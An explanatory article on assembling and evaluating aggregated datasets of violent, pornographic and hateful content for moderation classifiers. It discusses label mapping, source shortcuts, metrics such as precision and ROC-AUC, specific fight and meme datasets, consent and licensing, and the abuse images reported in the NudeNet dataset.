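# Building and judging aggregated datasets of violence, pornography and hate: labels, consent, licences and transfer between platforms

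## What an aggregated dataset of harmful content is

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a text, picture, recording or video contains harm, such as violence, pornography or hatred of a group. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to take down and which to send to a human reviewer. Developers of AI chatbots use them to filter what people type and what the chatbot answers. Classifiers usually learn from examples that people have labelled, and public collections of labelled examples tend to be small, so builders combine them. An *aggregated corpus* joins several existing datasets or collections under one *label scheme*, which is a set of labels with written rules for applying them. For example, *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) merges five public collections of memes into a corpus of 43,223 items, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025)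 reduces ten datasets to the two labels Safe and Unsafe.

### How a classifier learns from labels

During training, the program scores an example. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label a person gave, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce that distance. The procedure repeats these steps for thousands or millions of examples.

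Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral AI, shows what the score looks like in practice. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues describe in *Shieldstral* (2026), the model receives some text or an image together with a question, such as whether the content promotes violence. It computes one number for the answer "yes" (z_yes) and one for "no" (z_no), and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

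score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A threshold, here 0.5, converts the score into a decision. An operator who wants fewer wrongful removals can raise it, but will then miss more harmful content.

The labels are the only definition of violence in this procedure. If the annotators (the people who label the examples) marked boxing matches as violent, the classifier will learn to flag boxing. A *label error*, a label that is wrong by the dataset's own written rules, affects the classifier as much as a correct label does.

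### Why builders join datasets

Harmful content is rare on large platforms. The *base rate* is the share of items in a dataset or on a platform that are harmful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 29 hateful ones. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports earlier estimates of 0.003% to 0.7% for large platforms.

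Most builders therefore search for words they expect in hateful posts, or use an early classifier to rank a large pool and label the top items, rather than labelling a random sample. Both methods find more harmful items per hour of work, but they produce a dataset with a base rate far above the platform's, and its harmful items resemble those the keywords or classifier were chosen to find.

Labelling costs money and can harm the annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) puts the cost of labelling one dataset of tweets, with three paid workers judging each tweet, at about $5,000. *ALTO* (2026) notes that exposure to this material can cause vicarious trauma, and participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) pointed to reporting on Kenyan annotators who earned less than $2 an hour with inadequate psychological support. *Building Arabic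 NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits on exposure and a clear way to opt out. Some safeguards also change the data. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes how researchers removed videos they judged too intense before showing the rest to annotators. This is sensible, but a classifier trained on the remaining videos would have few examples of the most severe footage.

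The result is many modest datasets. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, reviewed 28 hate-speech datasets with English text. Half of them hold between 5,000 and 15,000 items, and most draw on a single platform, often Twitter. Calvi and colleagues describe the public moderation datasets for images as fewer, smaller and narrower than those for text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *UNIVID* that video that breaks platform rules is hard to collect and legally sensitive. They work at ByteDance and could build an in-house dataset around their platform's policies. A university group or a small company has no such stock of posts and moderators' decisions, so combining public datasets is often the only way it can get enough examples.

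### Datasets, sources and platforms

A *platform* is a service where people post, such as YouTube or Reddit. A *dataset* is a fixed collection of labelled items that somebody assembled at a particular time for a particular purpose. A *source dataset*, or source, is one of the datasets or collections that an aggregated corpus combines. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "source" for the website or archive where the content originated.

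The number of source datasets in a corpus is a poor guide to the number of platforms it covers. Five source datasets may all consist of tweets, while the single dataset in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

### One clip, from upload to model

Suppose a bystander films two men grappling outside a railway station and uploads the video under the title "Stunt rehearsal". The men are performers at work, nobody gets hurt, and neither knows he is being filmed. In the United States the bystander automatically holds copyright in the video. The site's terms of service, a contract between the site and its users, set out how others may use the video. The two men have no part in either arrangement. They did not consent to being filmed, and they cannot consent to later uses of the video unless somebody asks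 them.

A university team looking for fights finds the clip, downloads it, cuts it to ten seconds and discards the title and sound. Three annotators watch it. Two choose "fight" and one chooses "play-fighting", so the team records "fight" and discards the individual votes. The dataset now lacks both the context that would have corrected the label and any record that one annotator disagreed. The label is an error if the team's rules exclude staged fights. If the rules cover any visible grappling, the label is correct but will still mislead someone who wants to detect real assaults.

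*Annotator agreement*, the extent to which people label the same items the same way, would have kept some record of the doubt. Researchers often report it as kappa, a score that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. But an average over the whole dataset doesn't show which clips the annotators disagreed on, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for harmful posts combining words and pictures keep only one merged label per item.

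The team publishes its dataset under a licence for research use. Longpre and colleagues distinguish such licences, which dataset creators attach, from the terms that govern the original content, and the two can conflict. The dataset's licence does not by itself settle the bystander's copyright or the site's terms. Some teams avoid distributing copies of the content. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) provides annotations and metadata without the songs, and Tonneau and colleagues release tweet IDs without the text. This also affects consent, because an ID no longer retrieves a post once the uploader deletes it, whereas a copied file stays in circulation. A consent statement in a dataset's documentation may also concern people other than the uploaders. In *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos, the informed consent is that of the study's participants, who viewed and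 labelled the material.

Next, the builder of an aggregated corpus gets the clip, perhaps from a repackaged copy on a public repository. Longpre and colleagues warn that licence terms and details of origin often disappear when datasets are repackaged, and they had to trace datasets back through repositories, websites and papers to recover them. The builder then applies a *label mapping*, a table that converts each source dataset's labels into those of the aggregated corpus. "Fight" becomes "violence", and the rehearsal now shares a label with robberies and shootings from other sources. A *provenance record*, which stores an item's origin, date, rights, original label and later changes, would make the change reversible. If the corpus keeps only a file name and the word "violence", nobody can use it to find the mistake or act on a request for removal.

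Joining sources can also create a false clue. If all the fight clips are grainy and all the harmless clips come from another source in high definition, the classifier can score well by detecting grain. Grain is then a *source shortcut*, a feature that reveals which source an item came from and so predicts its label without showing the harm.

If the clip had been sexual, the missing consent would matter far more. Many such files are labelled *NSFW*, "not safe for work", which loosely covers nudity and pornography and in some datasets also gore, violence or hate; *VModA* (2025) uses it for all of these. The label doesn't show whether the person in the file agreed to the recording or its release. *Image-based sexual abuse* means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without that person's consent, and an abusive image can look the same as a consensual one. *CSAM*, child sexual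 abuse material, is illegal to possess or share in most countries, and a large collection may contain some without its builders' knowledge. Builders can screen for it by *hash matching*, which compares digital fingerprints of files with those of known illegal images but misses any image not yet on the list.

Finally, somebody trains a classifier on the corpus. The clip, like every other item, slightly changes many of the model's parameters. Deleting the clip from the corpus afterwards does not change the trained model.

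### Four modalities and two meanings of "multimodal"

The clip originally had moving pictures, sound and a written title, but the classifier received only the pictures. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a *modality* as a way in which something is perceived or expressed. For harmful content, the usual four are video, images, audio and text. The boundaries between them are not always clear. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) gives the example of a screenshot of a sentence. A person reads it exactly as they would read the text file, but a machine needs quite different programming to extract the words. Likewise, a classifier can receive a video as frames, a soundtrack, a transcript of the speech or all three.

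"Multimodal" can describe items that combine modalities. The Hateful Memes dataset, which Facebook AI introduced in *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), includes memes in which a harmless picture and a harmless sentence become hateful when combined. The word can also describe a collection that contains several kinds of file, as in the "multimodal" audit by Longpre and colleagues, which covers text, speech and video datasets. A corpus of separate photographs and comments is multimodal only in this second sense, so a classifier could not learn from it how a caption changes the meaning of a picture.

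*ShieldCLIP* (2026) points out that image-and-text datasets tend to give each item a single safety label. That label doesn't show whether the image, the text or the combination is harmful. Calvi and colleagues assess the image alone, the text alone and the combination, and count the combination as unsafe if either part is. Taken literally, that rule would count a meme as safe if its image and text were harmless separately but hateful together.

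### Measuring a classifier

The common measures start from four counts. In this invented test, 100 of 10,000 clips are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful clips | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless clips | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all clips that the classifier labels correctly. Here it is (80 + 9,780) / 10,000, or 98.6%, which is lower than the 99% that a program would reach by never flagging anything.

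*Precision* is the share of flagged clips that are harmful, 80 / 200, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of harmful clips that the classifier flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful clips but usually flags more harmless ones too, so recall tends to rise as precision falls. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 53%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average, which would be 60%. F1 ignores true negatives, here the 9,780 harmless clips that the classifier did not flag, according to lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a teaching group in Munich.

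Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same classifier still has a recall of 80% and flags about 1.2% of harmless clips. Its precision is above 98% on a test set that is half harmful. At a base rate of 0.29%, the figure for hateful tweets, its precision falls to about 16%, so roughly five of every six flags are mistaken. A precision or F1 score from an enriched dataset therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms a platform should expect.

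*ROC-AUC* does not require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Google's machine-learning course describes it more intuitively as the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and coin-flipping gives 0.5. A classifier with a high ROC-AUC can still have poor precision. If each of the 100 harmful clips outscores 9,603 of the harmless ones but falls below the other 297, the ROC-AUC is 0.97, but catching all the harmful clips means flagging those 297 as well, which gives a precision of 25%.

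When a dataset has several labels, researchers also have to choose how to average scores across them. Macro-averaging computes a score for each label and takes the mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-averaging pools the counts from all labels before computing the score, so common labels affect it most.

### Held-back items and unseen datasets

All of these figures depend on where the test items come from. Researchers usually hold back a random part of a dataset, train on the rest and test on the held-back part. This shows whether the classifier has learned something beyond the examples it saw. But the held-back items come from the same searches, annotators and rules as the training items. If grainy footage predicts "violence" in one part, it also does in the other, and relying on it will raise a classifier's test score.

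A *cross-dataset test* trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another. A *held-out source test* applies this idea to an aggregated corpus. The builder trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and can repeat this for each source in turn. A shortcut that works only within the training sources should not help the classifier on the held-out source.

A classifier may score poorly on an unseen dataset because the new clips look different or because their annotators followed different rules. For example, a classifier trained to count boxing as violence will score lower on a dataset that doesn't count sport as violence, even if it follows its training labels exactly. A new dataset may also come from the same platform as the old one. Training on one collection of tweets and testing on another changes the annotators and perhaps the definition of hate, but it doesn't show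 how the classifier would perform on YouTube comments.

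## Choosing sources for video, images, audio and text

The platform, the way a dataset's creators found the harmful items, and the source of the harmless ones all matter. If the fights come from a search for "street fight" and the harmless clips from a collection of cookery videos, a classifier can separate them by telling streets from kitchens, without learning to recognise violence.

### Fights from sport, film and football crowds

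Hockey Fight, one of two of the most widely used fight datasets that were released together in 2011, has 1,000 clips from National Hockey League games, each under two seconds long. Half show fights and half show ordinary play. *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory* (2017) notes that almost all of them have similar backgrounds and people. A classifier therefore can't use the rink to tell which clips are fights, but its only examples of violence are between padded players on ice.

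Movies Fight is smaller, with 100 fights from action films and 100 clips without fights. Published accounts disagree about where the clips without fights came from. *RWF-2000* (Cheng, Cai and Li, 2019) describes the whole dataset as extracts from short films, while *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) mentions football games and other events. In *Fast Fight Detection*, Serrano Gracia, Deniz Suarez and colleagues (2015) write that these clips came from public action-recognition datasets, which are collections of clips of people doing things like walking or waving. Their account is the most reliable, because two of them had helped to create Movies Fight. It may not conflict with the mention of football, since action-recognition datasets often include sport.

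Movies Fight takes its fights from films and its harmless clips from other sources. A classifier could therefore tell them apart by lighting, camera movement or picture quality, without recognising violence. Serrano Gracia and colleagues rescaled the clips to a uniform size, which removes only one possible clue. They also point out that explosions, blood and running are useful cues to violence in action films but rare in real incidents.

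*Real-Time Detection of Violent Crowd Behavior* (Itcher, 2013) describes Violent Flows, a dataset of 246 YouTube clips of crowds, half of them violent, averaging 3.6 seconds. All six example search terms in the thesis contain the word "violence", and most concern football and its supporters. A classifier trained on these clips will perform better on stadium stands than on demonstrations or crowded markets. In 21 of the clips, a peaceful crowd turns violent partway through, so they are useful for testing how quickly a classifier detects the change.

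Mumtaz, Ejaz and colleagues (2022) concluded in *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* that most violence datasets came from sport or film and hardly resembled real surveillance footage. One difference is that film and sports cameras pan and zoom, while security cameras usually stay still.

### Fights from security cameras and phones

UCF-Crime was an early attempt to close that gap. For *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) trained ten people to search the video sites YouTube and LiveLeak for 13 kinds of event, including fighting, robbery, shoplifting and road accidents. The searchers varied the wording and used Google's translations to search in other languages. They rejected pranks, news reports, compilations, edited videos, handheld footage and any video in which the event was unclear. This left 950 videos, and the team gathered 950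 normal ones under the same constraints. Both classes therefore come from security cameras, although not necessarily the same ones. Because the searchers rejected unclear events, the dataset contains few borderline cases.

The training labels in UCF-Crime apply to whole videos, which typically run from one to ten minutes. A video labelled "fighting" may contain only a few seconds of it. Sultani and colleagues designed their training method for such labels. They divide each video into segments, score every segment and train the program to satisfy this condition:

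highest segment score in an anomalous video > highest segment score in a normal video

The method assumes only that at least one segment of an anomalous video shows the event. A builder who cuts the same video into five-second clips and labels each one "violence" mislabels every clip that shows none. The test videos are safer to cut up because annotators marked where each event starts and ends.

XD-Violence has one label per training video and one label per frame in the test videos. According to *Real-world Video Anomaly Detection by Extracting Salient Features in Videos* (2022), it contains 4,754 videos from films and video-sharing sites, of which 2,349 are normal. Before using it, a builder should count how many violent and normal videos come from films. If the share from films differs much between the two classes, the look of cinema will help a model predict the label.

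Cheng and colleagues made RWF-2000 from short clips instead. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "real fights" and "violence under surveillance" in English, Chinese, German, French, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and cut about 1,000 videos into 2,000 five-second clips. They then removed clips that looked unrealistic or did not come from security cameras, and labelled the rest, half of them as violent. They applied that label to anything they judged violent, including robberies, explosions and shootings as well as fights.

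*Weakly Supervised Two-Stage Training Scheme for Deep Video Fight Detection Model* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes VFD-2000, a dataset built by searching YouTube for fights in particular places, with queries such as "beach fight". The team collected 200 videos across 20 kinds of scene, most of them filmed on phones or other moving cameras. Software split the videos at scene changes into about 3,500 clips. The team checked these by hand, discarded title screens, blurred footage and the like, and labelled 1,296 of the remaining 2,490 clips as fights and 1,194 as non-fights.

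Real-Life Violence Situations also comes from YouTube, but it mixes security footage, films and other recordings. It has 1,000 violent and 1,000 harmless clips. The violent ones include many street fights, while the harmless ones show people walking, playing, singing or eating, according to *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences*.

All of these searches favour events that somebody chose to upload and described as violent. Translated queries cover more countries, but they still miss assaults that the video's title doesn't mention. Security cameras also miss most of what happens inside homes.

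### Harmless clips from the same footage or from elsewhere

Most of the harmless clips in VFD-2000 show the moments just before or after a fight, so the same street, people and camera appear under both labels. Some are close calls, such as a punch that misses or two people running at each other without touching. RWF-2000 also has many matched clips, and *Real-time violence detection and localization through subgroup analysis* notes that this reduces bias because the same surroundings appear in both classes. In Real-Life Violence Situations, by contrast, a classifier could label many clips correctly by distinguishing a street fight from somebody eating lunch. Movies Fight has the same weakness, since its harmless clips come from other datasets.

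Published scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *CUE-Net* (Senadeera, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 99.5% accuracy on Real-Life Violence Situations but 94% on RWF-2000. One of the errors on RWF-2000 was a clip of a man throwing punches without fighting anybody, and a harmless class of walking and singing has no near misses like that. An earlier comparison in *Efficient Two-Stream Network for Violence Detection Using Separable Convolutional LSTM* (Islam, Rukonuzzaman and colleagues, 2021) lists several classifiers at 100% on Movies Fight and none above 90% on RWF-2000. But the best score on Hockey Fight was 99.5%, even though both classes in that dataset come from the same games. A nearly perfect score can mean that the classifier found a shortcut or simply that the clips are easy.

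The harmless class becomes a bigger problem when a builder combines datasets. CCTV-Fights contains 1,000 videos of fights and no harmless ones, so its users have to find those elsewhere. *Safety After Dark*, a project on public transport in Sydney, combined fights from UCF-Crime and CCTV-Fights with footage from Sydney Trains, and took routine activities from UCF101, a collection of YouTube clips of 101 kinds of action. The fights come largely from one set of sources and the harmless clips from another, which is close to the worst case for a source shortcut, where a model learns to recognise the source instead of the violence. A better starting point would have been the 950 normal videos in UCF-Crime or uneventful footage from the same Sydney Trains cameras, of which there were presumably hours.

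Serrano Gracia and colleagues had tried a similar combination in 2015. They added the fights from Hockey Fight and Movies Fight to UCF101, and counted two UCF101 categories, punching and sumo, as fights. About half of UCF101's categories are sports, so the harmless class was full of fast movement. Their best classifier scored 97.8% on Movies Fight but 79.5% on the combined set. Both the fights and the harmless clips were different, so the drop has more than one possible cause. Still, the 97.8% was a poor measure of how well the method could tell fighting from other vigorous activity.

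Same-footage clips also have drawbacks. The 2,490 clips in VFD-2000 come from only 200 videos, so they vary much less than clips from 2,490 separate videos would. Clips from one video must also be kept together in either the training set or the test set. A classifier trained only on the minutes around fights gets no examples of ordinary scenes, such as a quiet afternoon at the beach, which make up nearly all of what a real camera records. A builder therefore needs both matched clips, to teach the classifier the difference between fighting and not fighting, and ordinary footage from the same kinds of camera, to keep false alarms down.

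### Pornography labelled by site or forum

Builders of pornography datasets often label images by source. They download images from a pornographic website or forum, label all of them pornographic, and take the harmless class from general photography forums or other sites. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, was developed from material of this kind. The method is fast and spares annotators from looking at the pictures, but it mislabels advertisements and clothed portraits from the pornographic forum as pornographic, and nudes from the photography forum as harmless. Collections in which people judged each image, such as UnsafeBench, avoid this error but are much smaller.

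Forum membership also affects which bodies and styles appear. Commercial sites tend to carry professionally lit images in the genres that sell, while forums carry more of whatever their members reward. A private photograph taken in a dim bedroom may resemble neither, but a service trying to stop image-based sexual abuse would need to recognise such images.

The choice of harmless pictures matters as much here as it does for fights. If they are landscapes and office portraits, a program that measures bare skin will score well on the dataset but then wrongly flag swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and medical photographs. Avila, Thome and colleagues (2013) chose more carefully in *Pooling in Image Representation*, which uses 800 videos, half of them pornographic. They picked 200 of the harmless videos at random and found the other 200 with searches such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming",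 which return plenty of bare skin without sex.

### Hateful text, memes and videos

A keyword search affects both the hateful and the harmless examples in a dataset, as MMHS150K shows. It contains about 150,000 tweets with pictures, found by searching for 51 terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful words. Annotators then sorted the tweets into five kinds of hate and "not hate". Because the harmless tweets came from the same search, they contain the same terms as the hateful ones. A classifier therefore can't succeed just by spotting a slur, and it may learn from tweets that quote or reclaim one. The dataset lacks hatred expressed without any of the listed terms.

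Combining datasets can undo this advantage. Suppose a builder adds 100,000 random tweets as harmless examples. Hardly any will contain a slur, so a slur becomes a strong sign of hate again, and the classifier will be more likely to flag people who quote or reclaim one. Random samples such as HateDay don't depend on keywords, but they contain few hateful posts.

Hateful Memes contains 10,000 items constructed for the dataset rather than collected from a platform. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (Koushik, Kanojia and Treharne, 2025) describes its "benign confounders", which are harmless look-alikes made by changing either the picture or the words of a hateful meme. The same sentence can therefore appear under both labels, so the text alone is not enough to classify a meme. A harmless clip from just before a fight plays the same role in a video dataset. Koushik and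 colleagues found that a simple way of combining features from different modalities worked well on hateful videos but performed poorly on these memes. However, a constructed dataset is a poor sample of what people post, because its creators chose the subjects and the proportions.

HarMeme contains real memes from Google Image Search, Reddit, Facebook and Instagram. They are all about COVID-19, so a classifier can't separate the classes by topic, but the dataset is limited to one period. Its labels, "harmless", "partially harmful" and "very harmful", cover more than hate.

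The videos in HateMM come from searching BitChute, a video site with minimal moderation, for lists of hateful words. Koushik and colleagues count 431 hateful and 652 other videos, ranging from one second to an hour and a half. The harmless videos again come from the same search as the hateful ones, so they are not a sample of ordinary video. A classifier trained on them may have trouble with a cookery programme or a news bulletin.

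The M³ dataset shows how much a collection can shrink between download and release. For *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) gathered 3.8 million images with their posts from X, the Chinese platform Weibo and /pol/, a barely moderated politics board on 4chan. Software discarded images with no text or too much text, and posts with features such as links or hashtags, which left about 535,000. Three AI annotators then labelled the memes. The system accepted labels on which they largely agreed and sent the others to people, and the team dropped cases that remained ambiguous. Three graduates voted on the remaining 3,179 memes. The final dataset contains 2,455, of which 1,318 are hateful.

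The mix of platforms shifted along the way:

| Platform | Share of downloaded images | Share of final dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weibo | 55% | 22% |
| 4chan | 44% | 57% |
| X | 1% | 21% |

More than half of M³ therefore comes from a single board known for extreme content. Xing and colleagues chose the three platforms because hate takes different forms on each. They report that it tends to use open slurs on 4chan, is more often embedded in arguments about politics and war on X, and centres on national identities on Weibo. But if the hateful share also differs between platforms, a classifier can use language and style to guess the label, so a builder should count hateful and normal memes separately for each platform. The filtering also removed ambiguous cases, so scores on M³ probably overstate how well a classifier will perform in practice, where it will have to deal with them.

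M³ also includes the post that accompanied each meme, and some memes count as hateful only because of that post. If a builder copies the images and labels without the posts, the new corpus will contain harmless images labelled as hateful.

### Spoken abuse

Audio offers far less choice, with only a handful of public datasets of spoken abuse. Ghosh and colleagues assembled DeToxy (2022) from existing collections of English speech. Gupta and colleagues built ADIMA (2022) by labelling 11,775 recordings from the social network ShareChat for profanity, in ten Indian languages. MuTox (2024), by Costa-jussà and colleagues at Meta, has its largest sets in English and Spanish and smaller ones in many other languages. Some newer work is narrower, such as the 2026 Punjabi dataset, which covers only songs.

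Existing speech collections tend to have clearer audio than a shouted argument in a voice chat, because their creators usually wanted intelligible speech. Combining datasets adds languages, but a model can learn to use language as a shortcut for detecting abuse if most of the Hindi recordings are abusive and most of the English ones are not.

Videos can supply extra audio, but it needs to be used with care. All but 48 of the 1,083 videos in HateMM have an audio track, but each label applies to the whole video. The hateful part may be on the screen while the soundtrack is ordinary music, and Koushik and colleagues found that many of the videos are songs. Itcher notes that security footage typically has no sound. If a corpus took its violent clips from films and its harmless clips from security cameras, the presence of a soundtrack would reveal the label. Violence can also be hard to detect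 from sound, since a push or a knife attack may make no distinctive noise, as Serrano Gracia and colleagues point out.

### Comparing sources before admitting them

The table below compares the main video and meme datasets. The last column lists what each dataset is likely to over-represent, compared with the material a general-purpose classifier would process.

| Dataset and size | Harmful items | Harmless items | Likely excess |
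|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight, 1,000 | Professional hockey games | Ordinary play | Ice rinks, padded players |
| Movies Fight, 200 | Action films | Action-recognition datasets | Staged fights |
| Violent Flows, 246 | YouTube searches for crowd violence | Peaceful crowds | Football supporters |
| UCF-Crime, 1,900 | Searches for 13 kinds of event | Normal security footage | Clear-cut incidents |
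| RWF-2000, 2,000 | Searches for violence, security cameras only | Often the same place before or after | Public places with cameras |
| Real-Life Violence Situations, 2,000 | YouTube fights, including films | Everyday actions | Street fights |
| VFD-2000, 2,490 | Searches for fights by place | Mostly the same video before or after | Fights filmed on phones |
| XD-Violence, 4,754 | Films and video-sharing sites | Videos labelled normal | Film violence |
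| MMHS150K, about 150,000 | Tweets with Hatebase terms | Tweets from the same search | Explicit slurs |
| Hateful Memes, 10,000 | Constructed memes | Altered look-alikes and other memes | Hate that needs both picture and words |
| HarMeme, 3,544 | COVID-19 memes | Memes on the same topic | One period and topic |
| HateMM, 1,083 | BitChute videos found with word lists | Videos from the same search | One lightly moderated site |
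| M³, 2,455 | X, Weibo and 4chan | Memes from the same platforms | 4chan politics, clear cases |

These questions will expose most of the problems before a source enters the corpus:

- Which words, forums, films or programmes did the creators search, and in which languages?
- Where did the harmless items come from? If they came from somewhere else, can the builder get replacements from the place that supplied the harmful ones?
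- Does the harmless class include both near misses, such as play-fighting or a quoted slur, and ordinary material?
- Did a person judge each item, or does the label come from a model or the name of a forum?
- Does the label apply to the clip, to the whole video, or to an image together with its post?
- How many separate videos, events or accounts produced the items?
- What did the creators throw away, and will the classifier meet it in use?
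- Does the source add a setting, language or platform that the corpus lacks, or only another thousand street fights from YouTube?

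## Checking consent and screening for illegal images

Before downloading a source, even one that suits the corpus, the dataset's builder needs to check whether the people shown agreed to this use and whether any of the images are illegal to possess. An adult's private photograph may be legal to store in some countries even if she never agreed to its release. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal in most countries regardless of consent, which a child cannot give.

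### Why a licence is not consent

Many photographs in public datasets carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work on stated conditions. Dataset builders sometimes treat the licence as permission from everyone concerned. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, call this the "Creative Commons fallacy", because the licence covers only copyright, not the consent of the person shown.

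Prabhu and Birhane's main example was ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled web images that researchers had used for a decade to train and compare image classifiers. They ran existing models over a subset of 1.2 million images to estimate people's age and gender and to score each image for NSFW content. They used the results to choose which images to check by hand, and found pornography, covertly taken intimate photographs and voyeuristic pictures from beaches. Many of these were in classes named after swimwear and underwear. They could easily identify people in the images, including teachers and medical professionals, using reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture or face online. They alerted the curators but did not publish how many such images there were or where to find them.

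Pictures of people in swimwear are useful in a nudity dataset as harmless examples that resemble nudity, but some may show people photographed without their knowledge. The harmless class therefore needs the same consent check as the pornographic one.

*Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes three collections of images of people, JAFFE, CK and FERET, whose creators worked under ethics committees and obtained informed consent. That consent depended on terms of use that prohibit redistribution. Copying the pictures into a public dataset would break those terms, even though the people shown agreed to the original research.

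A useful consent record states separately whether each person agreed to pose for a photograph, to have it published on a particular website, to have it used in research and to have it passed on to other researchers. The record should also confirm that the person was an adult and explain how to withdraw. Scraped collections rarely have such records. Prabhu and Birhane list six large datasets and count no consensual images in any of them. One of the six, Tiny Images, held 79 million images, and its creators estimated that 23% of them, or about 18 million, showed people.

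The law is a weak substitute for such a record. According to Tech Policy Press' *Consent Not Nudity Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*, 110 countries had no law against image-based abuse as of January 2025. A builder who checks only whether a collection is legal where the server is could accept images that would be a crime to share in the country of the person shown.

### What 153 papers did with nude images

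Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025), in *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, examined 153 computing papers that used real rather than generated nude images. They found the papers by keyword and reviewed each by hand, noting how many images the researchers had collected and how they had treated them. None of the papers discussed whether the people in the images had consented.

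Almost two-thirds of the papers, about 100, created new datasets. A fifth of those named no source. Others named Reddit, Google, 4chan or just "public social networks", and people often post intimate images without consent on such platforms. Some researchers deliberately collected abusive material, for example from Reddit forums that the site has since banned. Another paper used images described as coming from hidden cameras or the subjects' own cameras. A few papers used search terms broad enough to return pictures of minors.

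Researchers then spread the images further by publishing them. More than half of the papers printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the face uncensored. To have an image removed or censored, the person in it would have to find the paper and persuade the publisher to change it. A quarter of the papers described labelling by hand, but they gave no details of who did it or what prevented annotators from keeping copies. Five papers released their datasets to the public.

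Cintaqia and colleagues conclude that researchers who distribute such images are taking part in image-based sexual abuse. The usual definition of that abuse depends on consent and has no exception for good intentions, so it can apply even to researchers who meant to protect people. A person who posted a picture for subscribers did not agree to its use in a dataset. The charge is strongest for the printed examples and the public releases, since hardly any reader needs to see the pictures to judge a detection method. It is weaker for a training copy that stays on one secure machine, which is still nonconsensual but exposes the person to far fewer strangers.

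Most papers in the review described neither protection against leaks nor a plan for deletion. However, the review could count only what researchers reported, and a team may have encrypted its files and deleted them afterwards without mentioning it. The documentation of a source dataset may be incomplete in the same way. If it doesn't mention consent, the builder should write to the creators, and assume that nobody asked the subjects unless the creators can show otherwise.

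### Abuse images in NudeNet

NudeNet, the dataset behind the nudity detector of the same name, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, reported finding nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images of minors in it. More than 120 of them showed victims the authorities had already identified or knew of. The charity, which runs Canada's national tipline for online child exploitation, used image-matching software and then reviewed images by hand. It did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the real number may be higher.

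Nearly 680 in 700,000 is about one image in a thousand. This sounds small, but it matters a great deal to somebody who takes a sample for an aggregated corpus. If *p* is the share of abusive images, the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 680 in 700,000, a sample of 1,000 images has a 62% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Some of the 680 may not meet a given country's legal definition of CSAM, but a builder who took a few thousand images from NudeNet for a "sexual content" class very probably stored some illegal ones, and paid annotators may have looked at them.

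The dataset had been available from a research data-sharing site since June 2019. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the trained model. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023), for example, compares nudity classifiers on three datasets, including NudeNet. The dataset had been in routine use for six years when the Centre published its check, although lists of known images and software to match against them already existed when NudeNet first appeared.

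### Why withdrawal leaves copies and models behind

After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the site. Everyone who downloaded the collection in the previous six years still has the files, unless they hear about the finding and delete them. The site distributed the dataset as a torrent, which lets people who have downloaded a file pass it directly to others, so copies may circulate without the original host. Some users will also have cut the images to a standard size, renamed them and merged them into other datasets, where a search for "NudeNet" no longer finds them.

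Deleting an image does not change a model that has already learned from it. The sure remedy is to remove the images and retrain the model from scratch, which the 29 projects in the sample could not do for models built by others. Prabhu and Birhane compared models trained on such data to blood diamonds, since later users benefit from the original wrong even if they never see it. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the model. A nudity detector outputs only a score or a label, while an image generator trained on abuse images could help somebody produce new ones.

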